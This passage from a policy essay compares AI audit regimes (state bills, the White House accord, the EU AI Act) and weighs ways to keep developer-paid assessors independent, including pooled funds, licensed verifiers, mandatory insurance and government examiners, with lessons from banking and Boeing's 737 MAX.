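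Each company could make its audit more useful without a new law by publishing the auditor's name, what the auditor was and wasn't allowed to examine, and the main findings. Experts could then compare the six audits, and a company that had bought a much weaker one would have to explain why. If all six keep their reports private, outsiders won't be able to tell whether any of the audits was more than a formality.

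### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most developed system of outside assessment, but it applies to fewer systems than many people assume. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the Act relies on existing product rules. If a device that uses AI to read X-rays already needs approval from a notified body, that body also checks the AI. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for hiring, lending and school admissions, the provider does the assessment itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the system on sale.

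Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are the main exception among stand-alone systems. Their providers need a notified body to assess their systems unless they fully apply official European standards or specifications for the Act's requirements. As those standards appear, more of these providers will be able to do the assessment themselves, so the market for outside assessment could shrink as the technology spreads.

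Where the Act does require a notified body, the assessment is fairly demanding. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, can see the data used to train and test the system, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's insufficient. It can access the trained model only after exhausting other reasonable ways to check the system. A provider that fails can't sell the system. Certificates for stand-alone systems last at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

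Providers usually choose and pay the notified body, as they do for medical devices. The Act makes shopping around harder, because a provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. A provider can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency from the start. For some police and immigration uses of biometrics, a public authority acts as the notified body, which removes that choice.

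National authorities designate and monitor the notified bodies. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems must register those systems in an EU database, but the public doesn't get the full technical file. A New York job applicant can look for an impact ratio on the employer's website, while a European applicant will often have only the provider's declaration that the system complies.

In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it also pushes back the first good evidence on whether the assessments help, probably to about 2029 or later.

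The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside assessor. The European Commission can evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so.

Self-assessment is cheap and may be enough for a simple system, but nobody learns how often providers are wrong. National authorities can already demand documents and test systems, but the Act doesn't say what share they must check. If each authority retested a random sample of self-assessed systems every year and published the failure rate for each type of system, the EU would know which types need outside assessors. The Commission could then use its power to extend outside assessment based on those failure rates rather than on lobbying by the testing industry.

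### The rules compared

The table also includes California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the sellers of AI audits without requiring anyone to buy one.

| Rule | What the assessor checks | Who chooses and pays | Who supervises assessors | What the public sees | After a bad finding | Advantage of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Developer | No dedicated body reported | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general may seek fines | None reported |
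| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the developer's framework | Developer | Nobody | Summary and redacted report | Fines possible for breaking the framework | None |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Whether safeguards are adequate | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Under secretary of commerce | Summary and redacted report | Developer must respond, and the government can suspend a model in an emergency | None for developers |
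| Connecticut pilot | What the IVO's certificate covers | Company, from at most five IVOs | State | At least the certificate, if a company uses it in court | No certificate | Better position in a lawsuit |
| White House accord | Whether controls work as intended | Developer | Nobody | No duty to publish | Board committee should see that the company fixes it | None |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Quality management, documents and sometimes the system | Provider, with some exceptions | National authorities | Database entry for most stand-alone systems | No sale | Permission to sell |
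| EU AI Act, self-assessment | No outside assessor | Not applicable | Not applicable | Database entry for most systems | Provider must fix the system before sale | Permission to sell |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on later laws | Depends on later laws | State agency, with the accountancy board for accountants | Registry of auditors | Depends on later laws | None |

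## What to require when audits bought by developers are not enough

If a draft bill lets developers pick and pay their own assessors, legislators could tighten the rules for those assessors, have them paid from a common fund, license private regulators, require insurance, or send in government examiners. Each remedy has its own sellers, who will lobby for it and try to shape it.

### Stricter rules for private assessors

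The smallest change is to keep the developer as the customer but limit its other ties to the assessor. Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposals, starting with share ownership: the lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and the rest of the audit team should disclose theirs. People who move between developers and audit firms, in either direction, should first wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, list their conflicts of interest in a public register, and avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue.

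The shortage of experts makes these rules hard to apply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many other experts hold shares in developers, and shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. The paper would therefore let a recent employee of a developer join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while someone without such ties leads the audit and signs the findings. It concedes that the subcontractor could still do all the substantive work.

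Limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client also has problems. Other professions usually set the limit at 10% or 15%. At 15%, an auditor that charges a developer $3 million needs at least $17 million in other revenue. A Big Four accounting firm would easily meet that limit, but a specialist might have to merge or leave the market. The limit also would not have helped in the case of Enron, which supplied only a tiny share of Arthur Andersen's revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

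Experience with financial audits offers only modest support for rules on auditor independence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the consulting that auditors could do for audit clients and required audit partners to rotate, but the best evidence that audits improved concerns the inspections the act also introduced.

Established assessors would support many of these rules. Desai, who runs one, has already asked for disclosure and minimum qualifications. Firms with large consulting businesses would probably fight a strict separation, as they did in 2000. The proposals' funding also needs scrutiny. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit whose funders include Fathom, the insurer AIUC and employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The paper recommends that governments buy frontier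 AI only from companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. That recommendation may be sound, but someone without a financial interest in selling insurance should make the case for it.

Brundage and colleagues do not think conflict-of-interest rules are enough as long as developers choose and pay their auditors. They wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. This December, six developers are hiring their own auditors under the White House accord.

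### Paying assessors from a common fund

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a fund that pays the evaluators, so no developer can reward its own evaluator for a favorable report. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests this, along with government funding. It also suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. These are options, but the framework firmly requires that a developer "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator", which would let the developer choose its own evaluator.

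The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for paying auditors from a central fund, though it changed several other things at once. Such a fund would also help small assessors survive. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their current funding "brittle and unsustainable" because many depend directly on the companies they evaluate.

A levy to fund evaluators would cost developers little. AVERI is trying to raise $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 100 evaluators would cost about $46 million a year. If six developers each spent only $1 billion a year on research, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, a levy of less than 0.8% of that spending would cover the evaluators.

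Nonprofit evaluators would have good reason to lobby for a fund, since it would give them a steady income and spare them from seeking clients. But the fund could also keep paying a mediocre evaluator for years, so it should let newcomers apply and publish how often a second team's checks agree with each evaluator's findings.

Developers could capture the fund through its board. A single developer can't cut off a strict evaluator's funding, but all of them together might, because they share an interest in easy tests. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers and is funded by them.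 Such a body could draw on the developers' expertise, but if they also control its budget and standards, it would resemble the accounting profession before 2002.

Drafts of California's SB 813 show how easily industry can get seats on a governing body. The June 2026 version reserved two of the commission's seven seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A law that creates a fund to pay evaluators should give most board seats to people without ties to developers or assessors, set the levy itself, and require developers to open their systems to whomever the fund sends. Without that access requirement, evaluators would still depend on developers' goodwill even if the fund paid them.

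### Licensed regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes these regulators as companies or nonprofits that compete to sell their services to the businesses they regulate. Dean Ball's "private governance" is similar, but developers would join voluntarily and get protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

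Supporters of these plans argue that legislators can't write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but they can specify the outcomes they want from it. Verifiers would then compete to find the best and cheapest way to achieve those outcomes. In Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, IVOs check products against outcomes the government has set.

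This could work well when outcomes are easy to count. Suppose a state allows AI agents that pay bills to make at most one wrong payment in 1,000. If one verifier's clients make 20 errors in 100,000 payments and another's make 200, twice the limit, the state can revoke the second verifier's license without knowing how either one tests.

The state would learn almost nothing about verifiers from their records on rare disasters. Suppose two verifiers have three clients each. The lenient verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the strict verifier's clients each have a 0.2% chance. After ten years, the lenient verifier has a 74% chance of a perfect record, compared with 94% for the strict one. Developers would meanwhile have moved to whichever was cheaper and less trouble. The state could judge verifiers on something it can measure sooner, such as how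 well a model resists attack in tests. But it would then have to know which tests predict disasters, and the plan's main attraction was that it spared the government that work.

Competition between regulators has gone badly before. American savings banks and mortgage lenders could once choose among federal supervisors, and one of these, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007. IndyMac and Washington Mutual failed under its supervision the next year, and Congress later abolished it. Banks with other supervisors failed too, so competition was not the only cause. But private supervisors would have at least as much reason to please their clients as these public officials did.

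Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raises another objection in AI Frontiers, that a government able to police verifiers would need the same expertise it supposedly lacks, so it might as well do the verification itself. This goes a little too far, because repeating a fifth of the tests takes fewer people than running all of them, and the PCAOB inspects only a fraction of audits. But the government does need some staff who could do the verification themselves, and legislators should worry about a bill that licenses verifiers without funding such staff.

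Fathom is the main organization lobbying for this remedy, and it once hoped to become a certifier itself. Developers will like the remedy more if it includes legal protection. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes OpenAI's alternative, under which developers would hire their own auditors and the government would set only the audit methodology. Fathom is right that a methodology alone doesn't determine how safe a system must be. Fathom also leaves open whether there should be one independent verification organization (IVO) or many. With only one, the argument from competition would fail, and the state would have given a private body a monopoly on regulation.

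### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would replace the paid verifier with an insurer, which loses money when it misjudges a risk. Each developer would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would either assess the developer or hire evaluators to do so. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little for a risk and lose the client if it charged too much. It would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer after the contract began, and could refuse further coverage until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, which requires little knowledge of AI.

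There is some historical support for relying on insurers to check safety. Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organization, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment would start fires. But insurance can also make people careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's checks prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

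Legal scholars disagree about how often that happens. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators because insurers set standards, monitor behavior and price risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little of this. After an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival may offer that client a lower premium. Some insurers encourage clients to comply superficially or hide information, because avoiding a lawsuit can be cheaper than avoiding an accident.

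*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases on both sides. It finds that the clearest successes nearly all involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, and that even skeptics accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find. Private insurance has also reduced smaller accidents. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that costly leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after one American state closed its public cleanup fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers.

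Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and closer to AI. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. AI insurers have the same problem because they often can't see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue from the cyber market that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout replies that insurers can still base premiums on size and type of use, and require specific protections. That would discourage reckless growth but do little to reward the more careful of two similar developers.

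Trout warns against a mandate that applies to many companies and every kind of harm but requires only about $100 million of coverage. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and no outsider would check anything. Trout prefers a mandate that applies to the few developers at the frontier, covers named catastrophic risks, requires at least about $2 billion of coverage, and bans captives. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write such policies, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk.

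Even $2 billion of coverage is small next to the worst cases. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy stops at $2 billion expects to pay only $2 million. The insurer bears just 0.2% of the expected harm, so it has little financial reason to prevent the rest. Weil accepts this limit and would keep public oversight for extreme risks, while making insurers disclose their assessments and holding them accountable for false ones. He adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security for models, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

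Catastrophe bonds could put more private money at stake. Investors would deposit money and lose it if a defined disaster happened, and the developer would pay them interest for taking that risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require these bonds as a condition of a license. But $10 billion of bonds would cover only 1% of a $1 trillion disaster, and developers would lobby for a narrow definition of "disaster".

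AIUC has an obvious interest in an insurance mandate. Trout works there, though other organizations funded the research. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and another colleague call for a mutual that would enforce standards and pool safety research. Big insurers seem much less eager. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

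An insurance mandate can be captured through policy exclusions, captive insurers or a cap on liability. A mutual insurer carries a subtler risk, because the developers would own the company that judges them. Under negligence law, courts often ask whether a company met the standards of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore reduce claims by keeping those standards low, as Trout acknowledges. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Legislators should settle the liability rule before they require insurance.

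### Government examiners

Public examiners don't risk losing customers. In American banking, they can read confidential records and order changes, and some work full-time inside the largest banks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar role for government in AI, with aviation as his model. His June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block the release of unsafe models.

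Examiners can still be lenient. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the two groups can be compared fairly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy and had fewer resources. The paper found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, though the KPMG case shows that such hopes can corrupt an inspector.

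Government supervisors can find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. An AI law should therefore specify what happens when a developer misses a deadline to fix a dangerous flaw.

Finding staff may be the biggest obstacle. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has substantially less. Developers can offer the same people more money than either institution can. Higher pay scales and temporary posts for specialists would help, but temporary examiners need cooling-off periods too, since many will return to industry.

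Politicians can pressure government examiners in ways they can't pressure a private firm. Curi reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. If those evaluators were civil servants, a hostile administration could replace them or cut their budget, as the PCAOB's recent history suggests. A friendly administration could do just as much harm by protecting a favored company. Fixed terms, funding from a levy and published reasons for each decision would make interference harder, or at least easier to see.

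Anthropic's framework offers several ways to restrain an agency. One of them, letting the agency act only on a list of specific violations and not on its own assessment of risk, could undo much of the framework's value. If a developer hired a lenient evaluator who found no serious danger, an agency that disagreed would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. Requiring the agency to prove its case to a judge instead would protect developers from arbitrary decisions without making the evaluator's judgment final.

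Safety advocates are the natural group to lobby for examiners. Agencies also lobby for bigger budgets, and a developer may welcome one federal examiner if that removes stricter state rules. Legislators should be wary of a bill that overrides state law on the day it passes but leaves the agency's funding until later.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency Amodei takes as his model, leaves much of the certification of a new plane to the manufacturer's own staff. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit of employees who approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that without delegation the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

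The danger became clear with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. A House committee found that 39% of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf and responded to a 2016 company survey had perceived undue pressure.

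The FAA also made mistakes. After the first 737 MAX crash, its specialists estimated that the unrepaired fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. More public examiners might not have changed that decision.

Yet the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became very safe. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who does the work and created penalties for managers who interfere with it.

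Delegating checks to a manufacturer seems best suited to parts that engineers have understood for years, and most dangerous for a new feature whose risks the manufacturer can play down. An AI agency could let a developer's staff run routine tests, then repeat a random sample of those tests itself. The agency should do its own examination of new abilities and safeguards. This leaves it a lot to do in frontier AI, because so much of each model is new.

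### Which remedy to choose

The right remedy depends on how many companies the law covers and how soon a failure would show up.

| Situation | Main remedy | What the law should add | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small deployers | Private assessors that a public body assigns and pays from a common fund | Fixed fees, random back-checks and an exemption for low-risk uses | Assessors reuse a template |
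| A few frontier developers | Government examiners, with specialists paid from a compulsory levy | Full access and limits on later jobs with developers | Budget cuts or political appointments |
| Frequent, measurable harm | Competing verifiers or mandatory insurance | Published error and loss rates for each verifier or insurer | Companies underreport harm |
| Rare catastrophic harm | Government examiners who can delay a release | Insurance for smaller losses, and no immunity for passing | A long quiet period makes weak checks look good |

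A single law may need to combine requirements from more than one row of the table. Hiring software has many small users and produces results that an assessor can count, so assigned assessors could measure bias and a regulator could compare their findings. A frontier model might cause a rare disaster, but agents built on it also make everyday mistakes with money and private data. Insurers could handle those mistakes while public examiners concentrate on the risk of disaster.

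If a government can't yet hire enough examiners, it could start with a team of 20. At AVERI's cost per person, this would cost about $9 million a year. The team could assign private assessors to the frontier developers, pay the assessors from the levy and repeat a sample of their tests. As the team grew, it could take over the most important tests, starting with those on which assessors and examiners disagree.
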